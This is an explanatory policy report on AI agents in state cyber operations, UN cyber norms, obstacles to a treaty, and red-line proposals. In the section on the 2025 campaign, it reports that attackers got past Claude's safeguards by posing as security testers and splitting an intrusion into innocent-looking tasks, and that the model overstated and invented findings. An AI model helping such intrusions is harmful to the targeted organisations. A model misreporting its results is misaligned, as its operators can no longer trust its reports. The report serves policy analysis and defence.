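# Limiting the Military Use of AI in Cyberspace: Treaty Proposals, Verification, and Open versus Military-Led Development

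## What does AI change in cyber operations between states?

States have carried out cyber operations against one another for more than three decades, using computer networks to spy on, disrupt or damage each other's systems. For most of that time, each operation depended on a few skilled people to find a way in, get past the defences and work out what to do once inside. Since 2025, AI agents, which are models that use software tools to plan and carry out tasks in many steps, have begun to do that work. The best agents run on frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their day.

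Two disputes follow. The first is whether governments should agree to limit the use of AI for attacking networks, and whether such an agreement would be worth anything. The second is who should develop the technology. Some scholars and campaigners want civilians to build the strongest models in the open, with methods and decisions that outsiders can examine. Others want armed forces and security agencies to direct the work, or at least to decide who gets the results. Both disputes depend on what the agents can do and how states already use them, and both of these have changed a good deal within the past year.

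### Espionage, disruption and destruction

Cyber espionage copies information without damaging the system that holds it. The intruders who breached the US Office of Personnel Management in 2015 sought government personnel files. Disruption stops a system for a time. Caracas, for example, briefly lost power while US forces were entering Venezuela. Destruction does lasting damage, as the Stuxnet code did to centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.

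Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) use these cases in *The End of the Gray Zone?* to explain why cyber operations have been good for spying but disappointing as weapons. A spy can wait and needs only one success, while a commander who wants a radar network disabled as aircraft cross the border needs the effect on time, and will probably need it again the next day. Russia tried something similar against communications and energy systems at the start of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but Ukraine recovered quickly. Where cyber effects did help on a battlefield, the attacker was already far stronger than the target and still needed troops to achieve its goal.

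The three labels describe outcomes, and an intruder can often choose the outcome. Someone who can read every file on a ministry's server can usually delete them too. A defender who discovers the intruder partway through cannot be sure whether the intruder was going to read the files or delete them.

### The steps of an intrusion

*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American defence contractor Booz Allen, divides a cyberattack into seven stages. The attacker first scans the target and gathers information about it. The attacker then breaks in, often through a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an outsider misuse software. The code or method that uses the flaw is called an exploit. Once inside, the attacker secures a lasting foothold, collects passwords and other credentials, gains wider privileges, and moves from machine to machine until reaching the ones that matter. In the last stage, the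 attacker carries out the operation's purpose. Espionage and destructive operations look much alike until that stage, though an attack on industrial machinery also requires knowledge of the machinery.

AI agents now work at all of these stages. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives the most detailed account of one at work on live targets. It describes a group that misused the AI company's model, Claude, in September 2025. People chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude then scanned several at a time, mapped their systems, looked for flaws and wrote exploits. In one sequence it worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. Claude then gathered credentials, tested where they worked, moved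 through the network, searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value. People authorised the use of the stolen credentials and made the final decision on what to take.

Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The group used mostly standard open-source tools and focused its own engineering on connecting them to the model. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as discoveries, so the operators had to check its claims. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

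### From April to December 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, measures how much agents have improved since then on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to work through on its own. In April 2026 it used The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, which AISI estimated would take a human 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations, became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model. AISI noted in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say how the model would perform against a well-defended system.

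AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, helped to review the design. Unlike in earlier ranges, the builders did not leave a weak route for the model to find. The model's one objective was to gain administrative control of the research section, and it received no hint about how to do so.

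AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The best single run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). These costs are for model usage. The range took five months to build, which is not an estimate of how long a human attacker would need to beat it.

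AISI got this result after switching off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that normally make a model refuse such work. That greatly limits how far the result applies to members of the public. It matters less for states, because a government that trains its own model, or gets an unrestricted version from a developer, has no safeguards to get around.

The network also had no person or AI system watching for intruders and responding to them, only automated protection software (Zorz 2026, *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*). A configuration error let the models reach internal services from the start, though without login credentials. AISI treats this as equivalent to an attacker who already has a foothold, so the test is better evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one. The simulated company was also small, with no cloud services or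 real users.

The best result rose from three successes in ten attempts in April, on a weak network with a planted route, to success in every attempt in AISI's November tests, on a hardened network without one. The two ranges differ too much to quantify the improvement, and AISI doesn't try to. AISI also saw the newer models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in its ranges before.

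A model that gets a perfect score on one network can still fail on others. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for offensive cyber skills, worked with OpenAI to try GPT-6 Astra on challenges that use real systems. The model solved 86 of 226, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

AISI considers its results to support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is much stronger evidence of the second capability than of the first.

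### What states have done with it

Anthropic attributes the 2025 campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but some parts of its account are better supported than others. The company could see what the operators asked of Claude and what Claude did, so it observed the agent's actions directly, though it has a stake in how they are presented. The figure of 80 to 90 percent is an estimate based on the pace and pattern of requests. Anthropic's report contains no evidence for the link to the Chinese state, so readers have only the company's word for it. Attribution, or establishing who carried out an operation and on whose orders, is hard in any cyber case, and AI has not made it easier in this one.

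Later disclosures add cases, mostly with looser ties to a government. In September 2026, Anthropic described a "Russian-aligned" espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations, a weaker claim than "Russian-sponsored" (Otto, 2026, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*). Two months later, Google published what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from end to end without human involvement. The targets seem to have been French media, entertainment and education websites. The analysts inferred from comments in the code that Russian speakers wrote it, but they named no state (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Google also mentioned a group with links to China that was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage. Booz Allen refers to suspected Chinese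 actors who "reportedly" used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country in August 2026, but this claim is best treated as a lead to investigate.

There is good evidence that AI agents have carried out most of an intrusion against live targets, and fair but mostly second-hand evidence that some of the people behind these operations work for states. In every state-linked case where anyone has identified a purpose, it was espionage. Most of the evidence comes from American companies, which report misuse of their own products and intrusions they investigate. Their reports are likely to feature China and Russia more than the United States and its allies, whatever each side is doing.

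Armed forces rarely publish accounts of their own intrusions. The American defence documents that Bahrami and colleagues quote on the value of cyber weapons are about cyber operations in general, and they date from 2017 to 2023, before any known AI agent could run an intrusion. A Pentagon advisory board urged the department in 2018 to turn cyber operations into a strategic capability, but the department conceded in its 2023 strategy that cyber capabilities deter little when held in reserve or used alone. The closest thing to a recent official view comes from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which warned in June 2026 that AI would transform both offensive and defensive cyber capabilities within months. The agencies behind that warning run cyber operations, but it is a forecast, not a description of their practice.

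Bahrami and colleagues think AI may turn cyber operations into weapons that can decide a conflict. In their account, these operations used to be limited by how fast human analysts could study targets, how many exploits a team could write, and how many campaigns it could run at once. Without those limits, an attacker might disable systems faster than the victim can restore them, so damage that could in principle be reversed would last. Two of the five authors work for Dreadnode, a company that builds offensive AI agents, so the evidence deserves close scrutiny.

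That evidence is much stronger for access than for effects. AISI's Zero Energy test, whose results came out in December, ended at administrative control and did not measure whether a model could stay hidden or do harm on a live network. In April Mythos Preview failed to complete a range that simulates industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-network part, so the failure is little evidence either way about its ability to disrupt such systems. Bahrami and colleagues also cite a theoretical obstacle from the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, who argues that speed, intensity and control trade off against one another in cyber operations, so that a gain in one tends to weaken the other two. Agents plainly add speed, but it is not obvious that they add control when they invent results or leave the noisy traces Google's analysts found.

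### The same skill on both sides

Software companies pay people to look for vulnerabilities so the companies can repair them, and attackers look for the same flaws in much the same way. The work differs only once the finder decides whether to report a flaw or use it. This ability is therefore called dual use, meaning that it serves both defence and offence, or both civilian and military purposes.

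The operators of the 2025 campaign took advantage of this. They told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small jobs that each looked legitimate. Penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to break into its own network, is an ordinary trade that involves the same actions as an attack. Much of the current attack software also comes from that trade. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says that the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 and traced many incidents to agent frameworks designed for testing. None of the weaknesses in those attacks was new. The attackers that the NCSC sees are mostly doing familiar things faster and more cheaply, whatever the Astra models can do in a test range.

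Defenders have gained too. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month, and that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, credits AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Anthropic gives the same reason for continuing to release capable models after the 2025 campaign, arguing that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also make it useful against them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in releasing Claude, but its argument doesn't depend on that interest.

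AI may not help attackers and defenders equally. A security update protects only the machines whose owners install it, and publishing it can reveal the flaw it fixes. The system that Google's analysts examined compares software before and after each update, works out which flaw was fixed, and attacks those who have not yet installed the update. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that attacks would probably increase as a result (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). No such increase was visible at the time, but the NCSC was reporting one two months later.

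## Why is there no treaty on cyber weapons?

No treaty bans cyber weapons, limits their number or defines them. Russia proposed a binding agreement in 1998, and governments have negotiated on and off at the United Nations since 2004. They have agreed that existing international law applies to computer networks, and they have drawn up eleven norms, which are standards of behaviour that carry political weight but no legal force. Since March 2026 they have had a permanent body for discussing the issues that remain unresolved.

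### What already binds states

The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. Most international lawyers accept that a cyber operation amounts to force if it does the kind of harm a bomb would do, so a state that used one to open a dam above a town would break the Charter. An operation that closed a stock exchange for a week would be a much harder case. James A. Lewis, an American scholar who served as rapporteur to several of the UN's expert groups on the subject, judges in RUSI's *UN Norms* (2026) that governments will not agree on a definition that would settle such cases, because the major powers want to decide them for themselves.

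This gap would matter more in the rapid, repeated attacks that Bahrami and colleagues expect from AI. Such a campaign might cause hundreds of short outages, none serious enough to count as a use of force by itself, and lawyers have no agreed way to assess them together.

The laws of armed conflict apply only during a conflict, so they do not cover the peacetime espionage for which states are known to have used AI agents. They require an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilian ones, and to call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. Someone has to make that judgement beforehand, but an AI agent chooses its route through a network as it goes, and the officer who approves the operation may not know that a barracks shares its servers with a hospital. States also disagree about whether deleting civilian data counts as an attack.

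Few governments dispute that existing law covers military AI, according to *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* (2025), a policy note from the Dutch think tank HCSS. Determining who bears legal responsibility is harder. The simplest case is clear, because a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whatever tools they use, and an AI agent is a tool. The harder cases involve rules that depend on what someone knew or intended. Sheptukhina (2026), in *Regulating the Unregulatable*, raises the problem of autonomous agents that cause unintended harm. Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, points out that legal scholars have paid more attention to autonomous weapons than to other military uses of AI.

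Several of the eleven norms are rules of that kind. Experts from 20 governments agreed on them in 2015, and the full UN membership has since endorsed them. Three of the norms ask for restraint. States should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, should not attack the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents, and should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. The other eight ask states to

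- cooperate on security,
- weigh all the evidence before blaming anyone for an incident,
- help one another against criminals and terrorists,
- respect human rights online,
- protect their own infrastructure,
- respond when another state under attack asks for help,
- keep supply chains safe and curb the spread of malicious tools, and
- report vulnerabilities responsibly.

None of the norms forbids espionage, and some are hard to apply to AI. An agent could crash a power company's control system while searching for passwords, causing damage that nobody intended. The espionage group that Anthropic caught in 2025 was using an American company's model, but the norm on territory places no obligation on a government that does not know about the misuse. It is also unclear whether a dual-use frontier model counts as a malicious tool. Lewis thinks the norms need updating because they predate cloud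 computing and modern AI. *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, similarly finds that AI's role in cyber security does not clearly fit the UN's existing framework.

Even the older questions are far from settled. Only 37 states have published a position on how international law applies in cyberspace, according to *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026). The African Union and the European Union have each adopted a common position too, but Sheptukhina judges that these statements fall short of a consensus.

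### From Russia's proposal to the Global Mechanism

After Russia's 1998 proposal failed to win general support, it asked the UN for a group of governmental experts, a small body that studies a difficult subject and reports by consensus. Six such groups met between 2004 and 2021. The United States blocked agreement in the first group. The next two, in 2010 and 2013, laid the basis for the 2015 norms, which Lewis calls the high-water mark of the process.

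The dispute that most shaped these texts was over the laws of armed conflict. Western governments wanted the reports to say that those laws apply to cyber operations. Russia and China replied that naming them would legitimise war in cyberspace, which ought to be a "zone of peace". The 2015 group compromised by listing the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction without saying that they come from the laws of war. That compromise lasted until 2017, when the fifth group broke up without a report after Cuba's expert publicly rejected text on self-defence and the laws of war. The sixth group did name those laws in 2021, adding that they apply only in armed conflict and that mentioning them does not encourage it.

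The Russian and Chinese objection is legally weak, because the Geneva Conventions have restrained armies for generations without anyone taking them as approval of war. Lewis calls the "zone of peace" absurd, especially coming from those two governments. He adds that some Western governments did not mind the deadlock, since it put no new limits on their own cyber operations.

From 2019 the General Assembly also opened the talks to every member state, through an open-ended working group. A second working group ran from 2021 to July 2025. Its final report, adopted by consensus, reaffirms that the UN Charter applies, repeats the eleven norms, and allows that states could develop more over time. States proposed two additions during the talks, on access to information technology and on countermeasures, but adopted neither.

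Because every state had to accept every sentence, negotiators avoided substantive commitments on the most important subjects. They routinely excluded espionage and dealt with offensive operations only in general terms. I doubt that replacing the consensus rule with majority voting would have helped much. The General Assembly can adopt a treaty by majority, but the treaty binds only the states that join it. If the main cyber powers stayed out, it would mostly restrain countries that would not have launched attacks anyway.

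The working group's permanent successor is called the Global Mechanism. It holds a plenary each year and will review its working methods in the fifth year. Two smaller groups will do the more technical work, one on specific threats and the other on helping countries build up their defences.

The UN Global Mechanism's organisational session in March 2026 went badly, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. Russia opened by disputing the nomination of the chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador. Russia, Iran, China and a few others then insisted that member states approve the leaders of the two smaller groups by consensus, while a much larger coalition was content to let López appoint them. Member states did not agree on how to choose the leaders or on the agenda for July.

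The first full plenary, from 20 to 24 July, made more progress on procedure than on substance. Delegations adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027, and the leaders of the smaller groups had started work by the end of the week. Some states still think the existing framework is sufficient and only needs to be put into practice, while others want new legal obligations. The Russian delegation again pressed for binding agreements, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian association that supports the same aim. Member states also excluded 50 of the 92 outside organisations that had applied to take part. Any one state could block an applicant without giving a reason.

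López promised to preserve consensus but asked for flexibility. In her closing remarks, recorded in the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), she warned that consensus "cannot in practice become an endless negotiation over every word". EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* suggests judging the mechanism's first five years by a list of modest results that includes a working directory of crisis contacts and a shared understanding of how the norms apply to ransomware, but not a treaty.

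### Treaties on neighbouring subjects

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in 2024, is the first global treaty on the subject. It requires governments to make hacking and related acts criminal offences and to help one another investigate them. Sheptukhina notes that it regulates criminal activity, not the conduct of states in cyber warfare, so a government that joins has not promised to stop its own army from hacking.

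The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a treaty on AI for signature in the same year. It is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law. These two exceptions cover nearly everyone who would run a state's cyber operations.

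### Why states refuse

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, gave the classic sceptical case in *Cybersecurity Treaties* (2011). He argued that the United States could not expect rivals to accept limits unless it accepted deep limits itself, including on its intelligence services. No major power has shown any wish to accept such limits. The difficulty is partly technical because spying and sabotage share most of their steps, so a ban on preparing attacks would also prohibit much spying.

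One reply is to leave espionage unrestricted and forbid only disruption and damage, much as the norm on infrastructure already does. (The United States and China drew a different line in 2015, between commercial spying and other espionage.) Governments would find this narrower ban much easier to accept, but it would permit every stage of an intrusion except the last, including planting code in a foreign power grid.

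Secrecy is another obstacle. Inspectors can count missiles without disabling them, but an exploit loses most of its value once the target learns of the flaw and repairs it. Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, American scholars of cyber strategy, argued in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (2018) that states struggle to measure one another's strength in cyberspace or to predict what a cyber weapon will do. Negotiators cannot agree on a fair reduction without some idea of what each state has.

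Sheptukhina accepts that nobody can usefully count cyber capabilities, and concludes that an agreement should regulate conduct instead. This seems right to me, and it answers much of the objection, since many laws of war restrict what soldiers do without counting their rifles. Lewis adds that states could exchange rough indicators such as budgets, doctrines and the size of their cyber forces. AI may also make strength a little easier to measure, because much of an agent's skill lies in a general model. AISI can test a model on a simulated network without revealing any particular flaw to a future target, though a government would still have to let someone test its model, which is a lot to ask.

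States also differ in how much they depend on networks and how well they can attack them. Lewis writes that Russia's aim in 1998 was to hold back the United States in a technology where Russia and others were far behind. The United States and its allies have distrusted a binding agreement ever since, in part because Russia proposed it. Goldsmith's argument about concessions also applies, since the country with the most advanced capabilities would give up the most.

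That country may also have the most to protect. American hospitals and power companies gain nothing directly from their government's ability to break into foreign ones, so heavy dependence on networks is a reason for limits as well as against them. Which reason is stronger depends on how long the country's lead lasts. The low cost of the intrusions in AISI's tests suggests that a large staff of skilled hackers is a less durable advantage than it used to be. But a government that expects to keep the best models for itself may conclude that its lead will last.

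Many attackers do not work for any government, so a treaty between governments would not bind them. Criminals could still attack a state that complied, and any state could blame them for its own violations. Nuclear agreements largely avoid this problem because very few organisations other than states could build a warhead. The usual answer is to make each government responsible for what happens on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this by requiring its members to outlaw the banned activities at home, and the 2015 norm on territory is a weaker, voluntary version. This works only where governments can and will police their own hackers, and some are unwilling because they find those hackers useful.

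Goldsmith's last political objection concerns speech. Russia prefers the term "information security" to "cyber security", and the Russian term can cover what people read as well as the machines they read it on. Western governments fear that a treaty using this broader term would give censorship a legal justification. Lewis likewise writes that Russia would like to use an agreement to constrain speech. NAIIS wants the Global Mechanism to move towards obligations that reflect Russia's concept of a UN convention on "international information security".

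It should be possible to draft a treaty that covers damage to systems but not content. Russian sponsorship also need not prevent agreement, since the General Assembly adopted the cybercrime convention without a vote even though Russia had proposed that treaty too. But that convention restrains criminals, which every government wants, so I think it is weak evidence that governments would agree to restrain themselves.

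All of the sceptics mentioned here also doubt that anyone could check compliance, but Lewis thinks the main obstacle is that governments are not frightened enough. The Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and decades of arms control followed. Cyber operations have never posed a comparable threat, so leaders condemn them in speeches and move on. Lewis wrote this in March 2026, before AISI's results of April and December, and the technical evidence has become much more alarming since then. Still, no known AI-run operation has done enough damage to force heads of government to negotiate.

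### The separate talks on military AI

Diplomats discuss the military use of AI in separate meetings, where the great powers have been no keener on binding rules. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions, to hold informal exchanges on the subject. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against. The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier, but now objected that the text could lead towards "centralized control over a critical technology" (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*).

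UN members discussed military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, but the United States did not attend. Delegates considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep it out of decisions to kill people. They agreed on none of them, though most thought further consultations would be useful. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that Russia's representative was "adamantly opposed to any binding measures". Russia also demands a binding treaty on information security, so it seems to want that particular treaty more than binding law in general.

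China took part and supported a new UN process, but Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) expects it to be cautious about any constraint on its own forces. Many of the states present favoured an open-ended working group, the format used in the cyber talks. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might make the United States and Russia more willing to engage, because each could block the result. In the cyber talks, this arrangement keeps all the states participating, but the subjects on which the strongest states disagree tend to drop out of the text.

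In September, UNIDIR published *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), which draws on the cyber talks for lessons about cooperation, accountability and confidence building in future discussions of military AI. The institute's director, Robin Geiss, said in a lecture in Beijing that a global convention was unrealistic in the present climate. He suggested a narrower step, a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds that scientists would define (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). He would like the United States and China to take it up first. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Arab News, 2026) reports that parallel talks on autonomous weapons, which concern physical force, ended in November with little more than an agreement to hold more talks.

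These forums have not focused on AI-run cyber operations. The June exchanges dealt mostly with conventional warfare, especially the choice of targets, and the working group on cyber security that ended in 2025 had no mandate to address AI. The UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance covers civilian AI. López co-chairs that dialogue and leads the Global Mechanism, so she is well placed to connect the two if member states let her. Thailand has already asked for AI to be a priority in the Mechanism's group on building up defences, which is due to meet for the first time between 7 and 11 December.

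## What would an agreement on AI in cyberspace forbid?

Diplomats have barely begun to discuss AI-run cyber operations, so most ideas for rules come from scholars, companies, research institutes and campaigners. They disagree about what a rule should cover. Some would put targets such as hospitals and power grids off limits, while others would forbid certain kinds of harm, whatever the target. A rule could also limit how much an AI agent may do without a person's approval, who may have the most capable models, or whether anyone may pass such tools on.

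### Rules for states

*Regulate Artificial Intelligence To Avert Cyber Arms Race* (2018), by the Oxford philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, called for an international doctrine on the use of AI in cyber defence. They expected AI to cut the time needed to deal with an attack from days to hours, and to let a state strike back at the source without knowing who was behind it. They feared that each side would retaliate more fiercely until one used physical force. They asked NATO and the EU to take three steps to prepare for action by the UN.

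The first step is for states to set legal boundaries by agreeing on which targets are legitimate and what counts as a proportionate response. Taddeo and Floridi suggest borrowing from a 2016 EU directive on network security, which has criteria for identifying essential services such as health, energy and water. They don't draw up the list themselves.

The second step is joint testing, in which allies would have to try out their AI defences on one another before using them. They would also tell each other about fatal flaws in key systems. This would catch some dangerous mistakes, but it is hardly arms control. Taddeo and Floridi expect joint testing to improve the alliance's strategies, so a rival could reasonably see the exercises as training.

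The third step is monitoring and enforcement. States would agree on how to audit one another's AI operations, and an authority "with teeth" would rule on violations, with economic or political sanctions to follow. Taddeo and Floridi don't explain how an auditor would get access to secret military systems. They suggest the UN Security Council as the authority, but the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France could each veto any ruling against them there.

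None of these steps would ban AI from cyber operations, or even from counterattacks. Taddeo and Floridi wanted to regulate a practice they thought was coming anyway.

A year earlier, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had proposed a broader agreement, which he called a Digital Geneva Convention. The Geneva Convention of 1949 protects civilians in war, and Smith wanted governments to protect civilians from state hacking in peacetime. Governments would promise not to target technology companies, private businesses or critical infrastructure. They would report vulnerabilities to the software's maker instead of hoarding or selling them. They would also keep any cyber weapons they built limited and precise, and not spread those weapons. An independent body would investigate attacks and publish evidence about who was responsible.

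Smith's proposed duty to report vulnerabilities was not about AI, but it would matter much more now that agents can find so many of them. Intelligence agencies would probably resist that duty most, because they would lose their exploits. Microsoft had a commercial interest in the plan, since many of the flaws that governments hoard are in its products. No government took up the convention. In 2018, Microsoft and other technology companies made their own pledge, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which binds no state. Its signatories promise to "oppose cyberattacks on innocent civilians and enterprises from anywhere".

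In *Why the World Needs a New Cyber Treaty for Critical Infrastructure*, Pawlak and Géry (2024) propose a treaty based mainly on duties to act, because they expect governments to resist bans. States would hold infrastructure operators to security standards, criminalise attacks on infrastructure, share information about threats and help poorer countries build up their defences. Pawlak and Géry think states are more likely to agree on these duties than on prohibitions because many governments already have similar laws.

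Each state could choose which of its own services the duties cover. It would have to supervise every operator it listed, which might discourage it from listing everything. Under the 2016 EU directive, most member states named fewer than 500 essential operators, though Finland named almost 11,000 and took on the job of overseeing them.

A ban would need more precise wording. If it listed forbidden targets, states might treat all other targets as permitted. Pawlak and Géry suggest forbidding certain effects instead. In an attack on a wind farm, for example, the rule would cover harm to people and businesses rather than interference with the turbines' computers. Negotiators would then have to agree on how much harm would break the rule.

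The treaty would also need a secretariat, regular reports from its members and a way to settle disputes. Pawlak and Géry concede that the states most often associated with hostile operations might refuse to join a treaty with a strong disputes procedure.

### Red lines for AI systems

Other proposals start from the technology. A "red line" in this debate is something nobody may do or build under any circumstances. The World Economic Forum (2025) distinguishes red lines on use, which restrict what people do with AI, from red lines on behaviour, which restrict what the system does. Developers can try to build limits on behaviour into the design, whereas authorities usually enforce limits on use after someone has broken them.

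Chinese and Western scientists signed the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* at a March 2024 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. One of its red lines is that no AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or comparable harm. This rule forbids the capability itself, so a developer could break it without attacking anyone. The two Astra models that beat AISI's hardest test range are probably near that line and may be over it.

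*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes another capability rule. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (a compute threshold) and track AI chips to enforce the limit. The rule is meant to prevent the creation of machines far more capable than people, but it would also slow the growth of models' cyber skills. It would do much less about the skills that models already have, because the plan preserves access to current applications that its drafters consider safe.

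More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They urged governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The declaration proposes no specific ban on cyber operations. Computerworld's *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance* reports that the cyber example in the campaign's supporting material is a ban on the uncontrolled release of offensive agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure.

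The word "uncontrolled" limits the example a great deal, because an army that keeps such an agent to itself has not released it. The ban would restrain careless developers, and people who leak or publish these agents, far more than it would restrain armed forces.

In December 2025, The Future Society, one of the three organisations behind the campaign, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries in London to work out specific prohibitions. According to its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), participants were worried about agents that plan attacks and exploit flaws by themselves. But the two red lines listed under cyber would ban models that can exchange hidden messages and limit unaudited models' access to sensitive data and infrastructure. Neither would stop a government from attacking another country with its own agent. Participants broadly preferred using procurement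 rules, sector regulations and existing coalitions to waiting for a treaty.

Governments are about to miss the campaign's deadline. As of early December 2026, they have agreed on no global red lines, and no negotiation is close to producing any. At a Security Council meeting on frontier AI in September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In late November a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft deals only with non-military uses. The United States and the European Union both objected to it, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

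The campaign did help put the subject on the agenda. The week of the vote, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). If they met that target, the framework would arrive about a year after the campaign's deadline.

### Proposals since April 2026

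In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts published recommendations from their unofficial talks. The News International's *US, Chinese security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for military AI* (2026) attributes the most specific ones to Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University. He would forbid AI from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously and protect energy, finance and healthcare systems. He also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same phrase for different practices.

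Jiang worries that one country's defensive AI could respond to something suspicious, and another country's automated system could misclassify the response as an attack and retaliate before anyone has worked out what happened. He proposes a rule against autonomous attacks on nuclear command, but read literally, it would still allow a person to order the same attack.

The separate UN talks on autonomous weapons also centre on human control. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol during 2027, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations in November and that the talks will continue until 2028. If the talks produced a definition of human control, negotiators could use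 it for cyber operations too.

South Africa made a broader appeal in October for a global treaty on military AI (Patel, 2026, *SA calls for global treaty to regulate military AI and autonomous weapons*). Anthropic is pressing its rivals towards AI arms control, according to Goldstein in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Companies can make promises about what they build and sell, but not on behalf of an army.

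The table compares the proposals that are specific enough about cyber operations or AI capability to classify. It also includes a set of warning signs from Interface, a German think tank. The power-grid example below explains them.

| Proposal | What the rule covers | Whom it would bind | Treaty or norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2017 | Targets; transfer; duty to report vulnerabilities | States | Treaty |
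| Taddeo and Floridi, 2018 | Targets; proportionate responses | States, beginning with NATO and EU members | Regional guidelines, then a UN doctrine |
| Pawlak and Géry, 2024 | Duties to protect targets; possibly a ban on harmful effects | States and, through them, infrastructure operators | Treaty |
| IDAIS, 2024 | Capability | AI developers, through their governments | Norm, until governments make it law |
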